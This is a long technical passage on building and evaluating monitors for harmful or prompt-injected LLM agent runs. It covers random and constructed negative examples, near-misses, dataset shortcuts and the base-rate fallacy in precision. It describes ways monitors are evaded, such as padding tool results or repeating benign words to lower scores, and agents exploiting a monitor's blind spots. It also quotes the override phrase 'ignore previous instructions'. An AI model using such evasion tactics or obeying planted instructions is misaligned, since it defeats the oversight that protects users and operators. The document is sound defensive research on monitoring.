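- When Wang and colleagues gave the network the raw situation and action together, it effectively ignored the action, because the situation contained many more numbers. They had to compress the situation first. An agent's history can run to thousands of words while its next call has ten, so the same could easily happen there.
- Judging steps separately worked much less well than averaging the scores over a run. Accuracy on the real pushing robot was 78% for separate steps and 100% for whole runs. On the real lifting robot, classifying separate steps failed completely.
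- The method worked in rounds. On the lifting data, the first round found only 200 of the expert's 1,198 runs. The classifier then trained on the runs it had found, and by the fourth round it had 1,194 of them, with 9 false matches. For a safety monitor this is risky, because any harmful run that scores as normal would join the examples of normal behaviour.

The experiment is also limited as evidence for random negatives. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of seven kinds of artificial pair but didn't test each kind separately, so it's unclear how much the random actions contributed. Their classifier identifies who acted rather than whether the action was harmful.

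Negatives that consist only of random actions in baseline situations also fail to cover ordinary actions in unusual situations. For example, if an agent has already looked up forty customers, another lookup is an ordinary action, but neither the log nor the negatives contain that situation, so the classifier's output is unpredictable.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, studied classifiers that judge from a camera image whether a robot has completed its task. Because the robot trains to raise the classifier's score, it can end up in situations that the classifier never saw in training and wrongly scores as successes. They write that the negatives must cover the entire range of possible situations to prevent this. When they trained a real robot with a simple classifier of this kind, it failed every attempt at all three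 tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf.

Most agents don't train against their monitor, so they wouldn't search for its blind spots in this way. But the problem would return if a company used the monitor's scores to train the agent, or if an attacker could keep trying until an action got past the monitor.

### Adding random examples to known attacks

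A team that has recorded some attacks can add random examples and label both as abnormal. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of why this should help.

In their medical example, all the known sick patients have high blood pressure. A classifier that compares them with healthy patients may label very low blood pressure as healthy, because low readings are rare among healthy people but even rarer among the known sick ones. The same could happen in the shop. If an action has a probability of 0.001 in the baseline and 0.00001 in the recorded attacks, a classifier trained on equal amounts of both gives it a 99% chance of being normal, although the agent almost never does it.

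Now the shop replaces half the abnormal examples with random calls, each with a probability of 0.05. The action's probability among the abnormal examples rises to about 0.025, and its chance of being normal falls to 4%. The random examples keep this probability from falling close to zero, so the classifier doesn't accept an action merely because no known attack contains it.

The second benefit is that random examples make the ideal output easier for a neural network to learn. If normal data and known attacks lie right next to each other without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from one value to another at the border, and neural networks approximate jumps badly. Adding uniform random examples on both sides of the border smooths out the jump. Lau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a suitable network then learns at the best possible rate.

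They tested the idea on five real datasets and report consistent gains, in some cases on kinds of anomaly missing from the training data. They warn that random examples can dilute the known attacks, and that some will fall among the normal data, making normal behaviour harder to recognise. They use their theory to recommend how many random examples to add.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to agents. The theory concerns independently sampled points with a fixed number of coordinates, whereas agent runs vary in length and each step depends on the ones before. The floor also has an effect only where there are random examples, and these are spread very thinly over long runs, as the six-call sequences showed. The argument is strongest for single calls and short summaries.

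### Random behaviour as harmless filler

The other proposal instead uses random runs as the harmless examples. Suppose a team has ten recorded attacks and no baseline log it trusts. It adds 10,000 random runs, labels them all harmless and trains a classifier to recognise harm.

The classifier would mostly learn to tell competent behaviour from random behaviour. Suppose order lookups make up 40% of the calls in the attacks, because an attacker also has to find an order first, but only 5% of the random calls. With equal amounts of data, the classifier gives a lookup a 0.40 / 0.45 chance of being harmful, or 89%. Lookups are just as common in the shop's ordinary runs as in the attacks, so the monitor would raise alerts on good runs. If the shop had used good runs as negatives instead, a lookup would have scored 50%, which is no evidence either way.

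Random behaviour can also be harmful. Of the 13 tools in the retail tasks, 7 change the database, so a random policy tries to change something on more than half of its calls. Most of these attempts fail because the arguments are made up. A designer who notices that the classifier is relying on the made-up arguments might give the random policy real order numbers. This would make the random calls harder to recognise, but the policy would also start to cancel real orders and issue refunds that customers never requested. Nearly every change that succeeds breaks the shop's rules, because the policy never waits for the customer to confirm.

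If nobody labels the random runs, even a small share that contain harmful actions can far outnumber the known attacks. Suppose five of the ten known attacks are unapproved refunds and five are thefts of customers' addresses. Of the 10,000 random runs, 100 contain an unapproved refund and none contains a theft, since a theft takes several deliberate steps in a row.

| Behaviour | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Share labelled harmful |
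|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved refund | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Theft of addresses | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Only 1% of the random runs are mislabelled as harmless, but they outnumber the correctly labelled examples of unapproved refunds twenty to one. The classifier therefore learns that an unapproved refund is almost certainly harmless. Adding more random runs would make this worse, because it would add more mislabelled examples.

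Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because a random policy often causes clumsy kinds of harm but never careful ones, so the monitor would lose its ability to detect clumsy harm in particular. A lower threshold would work if the random runs contained every kind of harm in the same proportions as the known attacks, since all the harmful scores would then fall together and keep their order.

Statisticians call this problem positive-unlabelled learning. Some examples are labelled positive, and the rest are an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Some methods treat the mixture as negatives and then correct for the hidden positives, but they need an estimate of how many there are. Wang and colleagues compared two such methods with their artificial negatives. The two methods sorted 88% and 90% of the runs correctly, against 99.6% for the artificial negatives. However, Wang and colleagues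 set the share of hidden positives to 0.4%, although about half the runs in the lifting data came from the expert, so the comparison probably understates how well the corrected methods work.

Singh and colleagues met the same problem on their real robot. To close the gaps in their classifier, they used every situation the robot reached as a negative, including any in which it had succeeded. Success rates were 0% for pushing, 100% for draping and 60% for the bookshelf. They then had a person check between 25 and 75 of the situations that the classifier rated most likely to be successes, and added the real successes to the positive examples. With this change, the success rate was 100% on all three tasks. This fits the idea that mislabelled negatives do damage and that a few checks can repair it. But the checks also gave the classifier more positive examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether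 the improvement came from those or from repairing the damage.

A shop could filter its random runs with little human work. In a simulation, a program can compare the database before and after each run and discard any run that made a forbidden change. Banning the random policy from using tools that change data would be a mistake, because the classifier would then see refunds only in the attacks and would learn that every refund is harmful.

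Cleaning doesn't solve the competence problem, though. Real good runs would be better negatives in almost every respect, and an agent in regular use keeps producing them. Random negatives only make sense for a new agent with no history, and even then someone could run the agent on test tasks instead.

### An experiment that would settle it

Neither proposal seems to have been tested on language-model agents in published work. Developers who need artificial negatives usually have a language model write them. For example, *Trajectory Guard* has a model corrupt correct runs with steps that look plausible but are wrong. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which trains a checker for agents in simulated homes, used OpenAI's o3 to write one failed run for each successful one. In *RePolicy* (2026), a language model writes both the safe and the unsafe runs. These choices suggest that developers don't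 expect much from random behaviour, but none of them is a comparison of the two methods.

Data written by a model isn't a safe substitute for real, harmless runs either. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* mentions a classifier that was trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity and flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

The experiment itself would be fairly cheap. The retail tasks from *τ²-Bench* would do, because a program can check the final state of the database. A competent agent would produce the baseline log, and researchers would train the same classifier several times, changing only the negatives:

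| Negatives | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| None (a method that learns from normal runs only) | Whether negatives help at all |
| Whole random runs | Whether the simplest version works |
| Random calls in logged situations | Whether matching the situation matters |
| The same, with valid customer and order numbers | Whether obvious errors were the problem |
| Good runs by an airline agent | Whether natural outliers work as they do for images |

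The test set should contain good runs on new tasks, including unusual ones like the school with thirty lamps, and several kinds of harmful run, including the return made without confirmation and the email to a stranger. With 200 runs of each kind, a recall of around 50% would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The researchers should compare recall at the same low false-positive rate. They should also include a step counter and a simple table of tool frequencies as baselines, because a classifier trained on random calls may do the same job as one of these with more computation.

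One could test random behaviour as harmless filler by training monitors on the same ten attacks with three kinds of filler: unfiltered random runs, random runs with the harmful ones removed, and good runs from real work. The difference between the first two monitors would show how much labelling harmful runs as harmless hurts performance. If the monitor trained with real work still did much better than the one trained with filtered random runs, the main problem with random filler would be that it doesn't look like work.

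## Do constructed failures and near-misses train better monitors?

Random runs make poor negatives mainly because they don't resemble real attempts at a task. A designer can instead take a good run and introduce an error in one place. Most of the run still looks competent, and the designer knows where the error is without paying anyone to find it.

### Damaging a run at a known step

*TrajAD* uses this method to build its training data. The good runs come from AgentBank, a public collection that covers reasoning, maths, programming, web browsing and embodied AI, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world. *TrajAD* picks a step, preferably near the middle of the run, and introduces an error there. A language model then writes the rest of the run to follow from the error, and the number of the altered step becomes the label.

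There are three types of damage:

| Type | What changes | What it could look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | A wrong thought, tool or argument replaces the right one | The agent returns an item from the wrong order |
| Inefficiency | Extra steps achieve nothing | The agent looks up the order, then the customer, then the order again |
| Unwarranted continuation | The task is impossible or already finished, but the agent carries on | The lamp has already been returned, and the agent files a second return |

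This produced 31,742 usable damaged runs from 34,436 good ones. Pairing each damaged run with its original gave 63,484 runs. People who checked 500 of them agreed with 96.2% of the error-type labels and 94.5% of the step labels.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to say whether a run is anomalous and where it first goes wrong. They also trained a version without any embodied AI runs, to test it on an unfamiliar domain. The table gives the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for anomalous and normal runs, and the share of runs for which the model located the error correctly:

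| Test runs | Measure | Untrained model | Trained without embodied AI | Trained on all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | Macro-F1 | 70.4% | – | 81.8% |
| All domains | Error located | 5.5% | – | 53.8% |
| Embodied AI | Macro-F1 | 70.9% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Embodied AI | Error located | 11.5% | 38.3% | 52.5% |

To get credit for locating an error, a model had to name the step and roughly describe the error. The researchers required the description because models had scored about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. The preference for middle steps may have made guessing easier.

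Detection worked almost as well in the unfamiliar domain, so the monitor may have learned something general about errors. But the same procedure damaged the runs in all five domains, and a language model wrote the ending of every damaged run. If those endings have a recognisable style, a monitor could detect damaged runs in a new domain by their style rather than their errors.

The scores are also weak evidence of how well a monitor detects harm, because about a third of the damaged runs are merely inefficient and none contains an attack. More data of the same kind didn't always help, as macro-F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 runs and was lower with the full set.

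### Could a reader spot the damage from the topic?

*Trajectory Guard* trains its monitor on 5,752 good runs and uses damaged runs only to set its threshold and to test the monitor.

The monitor converts each task description and each run into 128 numbers. Part of the training moves a task closer to its own run than to runs for other tasks, using this penalty:

penalty = max(0, distance to own run − distance to other run + 1)

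If a task is 0.4 from its own run and 0.9 from another, the penalty is 0.5, so training pushes the other run further away. Once that run is at least 1.4 away, the penalty is zero. The negatives are competent runs from other tasks. The other part trains an autoencoder, as in LumiMAS, to rebuild the sequence of steps from the 128 numbers.

For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into good runs. Here is one of the published examples, from a telephone company, slightly reworded:

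| Step | Good run | Damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check roaming charges | Check roaming charges |
| 2 | Add international calling | Upgrade the wife's iPhone |
| 3 | Upgrade the wife's iPhone | Add international calling |
| 4 | Transfer the business landline | Transfer the business landline |
| 5 | – | Search for new apps to download |
| 6 | – | Check for scheduled tower maintenance |

A reader could spot step 5 from its topic alone, since nothing else in the run concerns apps. Step 6 fits the topic better, but it is unnecessary rather than harmful. The damaged run is also two steps longer, so a step counter might have caught some of these cases. In a subtler example, an agent fetching music charts closes the music app between two lookups, which fits the topic but makes no sense at that point in the run.

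The monitor scored an F1 of 0.92 on an equal mix of damaged and good runs. On the validation data, a version that only matched tasks to runs reached 0.82, and one that only rebuilt sequences reached 0.75. Gemini Flash 1.5, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.95 on the test runs without training for the task, which suggests that most of the inserted steps were easy to notice.

*Trajectory Guard* also reports recall on two external sets: 0.86 on 3,802 cases from a security benchmark called RAS-Eval, and 0.92 on Who&When, a set of 184 real, human-labelled failures of multi-agent systems. Neither set contains any good runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 1.00 on both. The runs also came from unfamiliar sources, and the monitor may have flagged some of them for that reason alone.

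The 3,802 cases in *RAS-Eval* are constructed too. Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025) wrote 58 sets of attack templates and combined them in different ways across 80 tasks. That makes about 48 variants per task, so the cases are far from independent.

### Near-misses on both sides of the boundary

Suppose the shop wants its monitor to learn the largest acceptable refund for a $38 lamp. It has good runs with refunds of $38 and 20 random runs with refunds spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. The smallest random refund will typically be about $480. A classifier that draws its boundary halfway between $38 and that amount would accept refunds of up to about $260.

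Now the shop alters a good run so that the agent wrongly refunds $45. It also adds a harmless run in which the agent refunds $42 because the customer was owed $4 for postage. The boundary must lie between $42 and $45. More random refunds would also narrow the gap in this example, but a run has many details that can go wrong, and random runs almost never get exactly one wrong.

The $42 refund is harmless but hard to classify. Cases like this matter because existing monitors raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent-safety monitors were for safe runs.

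Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, measured how much training on hard harmless cases helps. They used NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks, like "ignore". A text classifier trained on two other collections flagged 65.2% of these texts. When the researchers added NotInject texts to its training data, it flagged only 0.6% of the held-out ones. Its F1 on one of the attack collections fell from 0.770 to 0.730.

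Their full monitor combines a text classifier with hand-written rules, predictions of how far an attack would get, and checks for actions that an email requests but the user did not. They scored it by its mean F1 over five test collections. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the lower of the two. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 of 0.45.

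In the strict setting, which keeps false alarms on NotInject low, removing the NotInject texts from training had a dramatic effect:

| Training data | Mean F1 | False alarms on held-out NotInject texts |
|---|---|---|
| With NotInject texts | 0.451 | 0 of 113 |
| Without them | 0.038 | 6 of 113 |

The threshold probably explains why mean F1 collapsed while false alarms rose only a little. Without hard harmless cases in training, harmless texts with suspicious words score about as high as attacks. Keeping false alarms low then requires a threshold so high that most attacks score below it. Even with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.038 would mean a recall of only 2%.

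These figures come from a single split of the data. Averaged over three splits, the same configuration scored 0.400 with NotInject in training, and the checks on actions and context scored 0.386 without the predictions about the attack's progress.

The hard harmless texts used for training and testing also came from the same collection. A classifier could have learned to recognise NotInject's style, which would have allowed a lower threshold and so also raised F1 on attacks. A test on hard harmless emails from another source would show how much of the gain is real. The experiment also mainly tests text classification, so it doesn't establish that the same training would work for long sequences of tool calls.

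A capable language model may not need this training. Without training on the NotInject texts, GPT-4.1 mini flagged only 1.5% of them. It also caught 75% of the attacks in another collection, compared with 2.3% for the strict version of the email monitor.

Near-misses can only help if the monitor's input includes what distinguishes them from failures. One classifier that Abbasi and colleagues tested used tool counts and simple features such as run length. It flagged 38.7% of hard harmless runs but only 11.8% of ordinary harmless ones, even though its training data included both kinds. Likewise, thousands of paired returns with and without the customer's consent wouldn't help the shop's monitor if its log left out the messages.

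### Learning to recognise the generator

A monitor trained on constructed data may learn how the data was made. AgentDrift, the dataset Abbasi and colleagues trained their classifiers on, shows how easily this can happen, even though its designers tried to prevent it.

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had one language model write all the runs. They included attacks that the agent resisted, so that a monitor couldn't rely on spotting malicious text. They also included harmless runs that were hard to classify, some of which were misclassified by the language model that screened the data. A classifier based on surface features found only 55.4% of all attacks, and only 8.2% of those in which the agent obeyed for one or two steps and then returned to its task. They concluded that a monitor would have to analyse the sequence of actions to find the rest.

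Constructed failures and near-misses seemed to train a better monitor in one study. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 on tasks that were not in the training data. The monitor flagged 2.9% of the hard harmless runs and none of 218 resisted attacks.

But Abbasi and colleagues found that a classifier using only the frequency of words and numbers, and ignoring the order of the steps, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the same collection. The number "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless runs and 85% of resisted attacks, but in only 5% of successful attacks and none of the hard harmless runs. Removing all digits changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, because each category had its own template and many other words throughout the text also indicated the category.

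Monitors that didn't use the text learned a different shortcut, because attacked runs tended to have shorter tool results. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the result that contained the attack, the recall of the classifier based on tool counts and simple features fell from 77% to 3%. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift ranked runs from a second benchmark better than chance.

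Hashmi and colleagues checked their email monitor for a similar problem by replacing three strings specific to one attack collection: the target address, the word "confirmation" and the name of a tool. Recall on 500 attacks fell from 82% to 55% for a version that used text and rules alone, but only from 93% to 92% for one that also compared the email with the user's request. Comparing an action with the request therefore seems to make a monitor less dependent on a particular collection's wording. An attacker who knew the monitor's weights could still lower the score by repeating words such as "please" and "creative".

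### Tests on real failures

If training on constructed failures teaches a monitor about bad behaviour itself, it should also help with real failures. Kong, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a related task in *Aegis* (2025; unrelated to the firewall of that name). They took successful runs by teams of agents and introduced errors by changing an agent's instructions or replacing its output. They kept the 9,533 runs that then failed and used most of them to train models to name the agent at fault and the type of error.

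The table shows how well Qwen2.5-14B named the faulty agent. The scores are micro-F1, which pools the answers from all runs before calculating F1. The real failures are from Who&When.

| Training | Constructed failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 49.9% |
| Copying correct answers | 76.5% | 51.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 54.4% |

Training the model to copy correct answers more than doubled its score on constructed failures but barely changed its score on real ones. With further training, the score on constructed failures kept improving, while the score on real ones peaked after two passes through the data and then declined. Kong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the style of the synthetic data. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded complete or partly correct answers, helped less with constructed failures but more with real ones.

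A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained more, improving from 27.8% to 45.5% on the real failures after being trained to copy correct answers. But every run in these tests had failed, so the tests measure whether a model can explain a known failure, not whether it can detect one without flagging good runs.

Better imitation of real errors may not close the gap. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into worked solutions and trained small models to recognise and correct them. They then cut off solutions just after the first error and checked whether the model recognised it. On multiplication problems, Gemma-3-1B recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of errors that a version of the same model had made naturally. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 100% and 78% on multiplication, and 94% and 8%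 on Sudoku.

The inserted errors themselves resembled natural ones. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same step, and at least 95% of the natural errors had an exact match among them. Wu and colleagues conclude that context matters, because a model makes natural errors at points where it is prone to them, whereas the inserted errors fell at random steps. This may be less of a problem for a separate monitor, which need not share the agent's blind spots.

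Constructed failures can also make a monitor look better than it is, even if it never trains on them. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors from healthy runs and tested them on failures introduced by a program. Across nine collections of runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the introduced loops. On 30 runs without introduced failures, 11 of which failed naturally, the monitors' AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.42, worse than guessing.

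That sample is tiny, and Dubey recorded it with a setting that made the agent's choices more random than in the baseline runs. The kinds of failure also differed. In seven of the 11, the agent stopped without giving an answer. A five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven with no false alarms, so the shop could handle such failures without training anything.

For other failures, a designer could make the generator's style less informative by having the language model that damages a run also make a harmless change to another copy at the same step and rewrite the ending. For example, one copy of the lamp run might refund a stranger's card, and the other might refund the customer's gift card at her request. The second copy would also be a harmless case that is hard to tell from a failure. The instructions for the two changes should be as similar as possible, because AgentDrift's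 categories were easy to tell apart even though one model had written them all. A word-frequency classifier can check the result with little compute. If it can separate the two sets of runs almost perfectly, a more complex monitor can probably rely on the same differences in wording.

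## Why are most alerts false when harm is rare?

In many of the tests described so far, a third or more of the runs were bad. Bad runs should be much rarer in real use, because a shop would switch off an agent that did harm that often. That makes precision much lower than in these tests.

### Counting true and false alerts

Suppose that the shop's monitor flags 80% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, and that the agent completes 100,000 runs. Only the base rate changes between the rows:

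| Base rate | Bad runs | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The same counting gives the precision formula from the first section. With *N* runs, a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the monitor raises *N* × *b* × *r* true alerts and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false ones. Dividing true alerts by all alerts cancels *N* and leaves the formula.

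It is often easier to think about the number of false alerts for each true one:

false alerts per true alert = (1 − b) / b × f / r

The shop's work determines (1 − *b*)/*b*, which is 1 at a base rate of 50%, 49 at 2% and 999 at 0.1%. The monitor determines *f*/*r*, which is 1/16 here. Multiplying the two gives about 3 false alerts for each true one at the 2% base rate and about 62 at 0.1%. For at least half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate can be at most 1.6% at the 2% base rate and 0.08% at 0.1%.

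When harm becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. In an example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a deepfake defence that stops 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks, and 8.3% when 0.1% are. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%. The AUROC is the same at both base rates because it depends on how attacks score relative to harmless interactions, not on how many there are of each.

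### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to overlook the base rate when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

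Axelsson then applied this to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves about ten records, about 20 of the million records come from intrusions. A detector that catches all of them and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of about 66%. If its recall falls to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if it wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 1,000, precision drops to 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector's performance, and found that the published anomaly detectors had rates at least ten times too high for this network.

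Axelsson acknowledged that the intrusion rate was a guess, but the argument has held up. Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the fallacy "remains in effect" because researchers still lack a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

A search for malicious instructions on the web shows that most alerts can be false even when very few harmless pages are flagged. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches. Of 20,350 matching pages, 9,676 contained a real instruction to an AI system. The phrase list wrongly flagged only about 1 page in 110,000, but more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms. Many harmless pages match because they discuss such attacks. Google's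 own scan also kept finding research papers and educational blog posts.

These figures suggest that planted instructions are rare, but they don't give a base rate for hijacked agents. Agents don't visit pages at random, and they also read emails and databases. Most agents that read a planted instruction may also ignore it. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. The phrase list must also have missed an unknown number of instructions.

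### What eleven evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues examined whether tests of agent monitors account for how rare harm is. They found eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' runs, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, *TrajAD* and *Trajectory Guard*. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, 16% to 86% of the runs were bad. No evaluation varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. The search was not systematic, so it may have missed some evaluations.

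A useless monitor can score well when so many of the test runs are bad. A test set in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* has the highest share of bad runs, 86.3%. A monitor that flagged every run in that set would have a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.93. At a 2% base rate, the same monitor would have a precision of 2% and an F1 of 0.04.

A reader can often adjust a published precision figure for a different base rate. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes fixing a reference base rate and reweighting the true and false alerts to match it. Going from an even mix of good and bad runs to one where 2% are bad multiplies the number of false alerts per true alert by 49. TraceAegis had a precision of 93% on the hospital agent with GPT-OSS-120B, apparently on an even mix. Its precision would be about 21% if 2% of runs were bad.

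### The same monitors at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own test on AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic runs from the previous section. They trained several detectors on 8,775 runs and tested them on 831 attacked runs, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 hard harmless ones:

- The *behaviour model* is a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features. It uses ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of steps and the length of tool results.
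- The *combined model* adds how often the agent called each tool.
- The *sequence model* is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
- The *text model* counts words and word pairs in everything the run contains, including the attacker's text.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, the released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each step serves the user's request. They ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

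The trained detectors used a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, and it was not adjusted afterwards. Choosing the threshold on the test runs would have overstated their performance, because a real user has to choose one before knowing which new runs are bad. AlignmentCheck used its own rule, which flags a run if it flags any step.

Half the runs in the test set were attacks, so the researchers measured recall and the false-positive rate on the full set and used the formula to calculate precision at a 2% attack rate. Discarding attacks until they made up 2% of the runs would have left only 17, alongside 825 harmless runs. An earlier version of the study did this, and its confidence interval for the combined model was about two and a half times as wide.

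| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Sonnet | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |
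| Text model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the combined model raises mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. In 1,000 runs with 20 attacks, it catches 15 attacks and raises 188 false alerts, or 12.2 for each true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.004, or one true alert in 250.

The sequence model's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision is three times as high (95% confidence interval for its precision: 0.184 to 0.328). It catches 14 of the 20 attacks and raises about 44 false alerts. Part of the difference in precision comes from the threshold, which was stricter on new runs than in training, so the model caught 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%.

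Abbasi and colleagues also calculated average precision at a 2% attack rate, which compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the mean precision over all thresholds, with each threshold weighted by the additional attacks it catches. The combined model scored 0.232 and the sequence model scored 0.382, so the sequence model is better, though by a smaller margin than in the precision column.

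Average precision and AUROC can also rank two detectors in opposite orders. AlignmentCheck with Llama has a higher AUROC than the behaviour model (0.856 against 0.830) but a lower average precision when 2% of runs are attacks (0.089 against 0.152). Presumably it gives some harmless runs scores as high as those of the clearest attacks. A few such runs hardly affect the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of runs, but they greatly reduce average precision when there are 49 harmless runs for every attack.

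### Which harmless runs?

The false-positive rate in the formula is an average over the harmless runs in the test, so it depends on those runs as well as on the monitor. The combined model flags hard harmless runs much more often than ordinary ones, and 27% of the harmless runs in the test were hard. With a smaller share of hard runs, its overall rate of 19.2% would be lower.

With the attack rate held at 2%, changing only this mix moves the model's precision a long way:

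| Harmless runs in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard cases | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard cases only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

AgentDrift sets the share of hard cases at 27%, and nobody has shown that this resembles any company's real traffic. The right share would also differ between companies and change over time. In the shop, unusual but legitimate returns might increase after Christmas, which would lower precision even if the monitor and the attackers stayed the same.

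Runs in which the agent resisted an attack are also harmless, and the combined model flagged 21.8% of them. Abbasi and colleagues left these runs out of the precision figures. A security team might well want to know about a failed attack, so an alert for one isn't really false. Evaluators need to state how they count such alerts.

### Why the near-perfect scores don't help

The text model seems to avoid this problem, as it raised no false alerts. Abbasi and colleagues built a detector to DriftNet's published design, and it did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pinjari and Saint-Germain published a similar score for DriftNet itself.

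These scores mostly reflect the templates described in the previous section, which gave each category of run its own wording. Pinjari and Saint-Germain documented some of these patterns. They had given the language model one worked example for each kind of run, and it tended to reuse the details. An address at the made-up domain ext-audit.com appears in 29% of the planted instructions, and the sum of $5,000 appears in 75% of the hard harmless runs.

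They also found a shortcut that needs no model of behaviour. Each run has a fictional user with a company and a list of contacts. The jobs that generated the different kinds of run started at the same time, and in four of the five domains most users ended up in only one kind of run. A lookup finds the same user in the training data and predicts the category that user appeared in most often. It was right about whether a run was attacked 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. In the email domain, where all kinds of run shared the same users, it was right only 47.7% of the time.

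This leak doesn't seem to explain the near-perfect scores. Abbasi and colleagues split the data again so that no user appeared in both training and test runs, and found no measurable drop in AUROC in any of 25 comparisons. Hiding the names barely affected the text model either. The formula can't correct for any shortcuts, because it is valid only if recall and the false-positive rate are the same in real use as in the test.

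Even if the data were realistic, 825 harmless runs would be too few to show that a monitor works when attacks are very rare. With no false alerts in 825 runs, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%. Precision would then be at least 77% at a 2% attack rate, but could be as low as about 15% at 0.1%.

### What a precision figure needs beside it

An evaluation should therefore report precision together with the base rate it assumes. Since the real base rate is usually unknown, a range is better than a single value, and both Abbasi and colleagues and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommend one. The following details matter too:

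- **The harmless runs.** The evaluation should give a separate false-positive rate for each kind of harmless run, so that readers can work out the average for their own mix.
- **The threshold.** It should explain how the researchers chose the threshold, and on which data.
- **The number of harmless runs.** If a monitor raises no false alerts in *n* harmless runs, its true rate could still be about 3/*n*. A shop that expects 0.1% of its runs to be bad, and wants half its alerts to be true at 80% recall, would need about 3,700 harmless runs without a single false alert.
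- **The unit.** A false-positive rate per tool call can't stand in for a rate per run.

A monitor's "false-positive rate" can mean the share of calls or the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, and the rate per run can be much higher. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of calls and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 18% of good runs that are 50 calls long. In practice mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers that share, but the rate per call isn't enough to calculate by how much. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a detector for agents that leak information, set one threshold to halt at most 5% of the runs in which the agent refused to leak. At this threshold the detector flagged only 0.1% of the calls in those runs.

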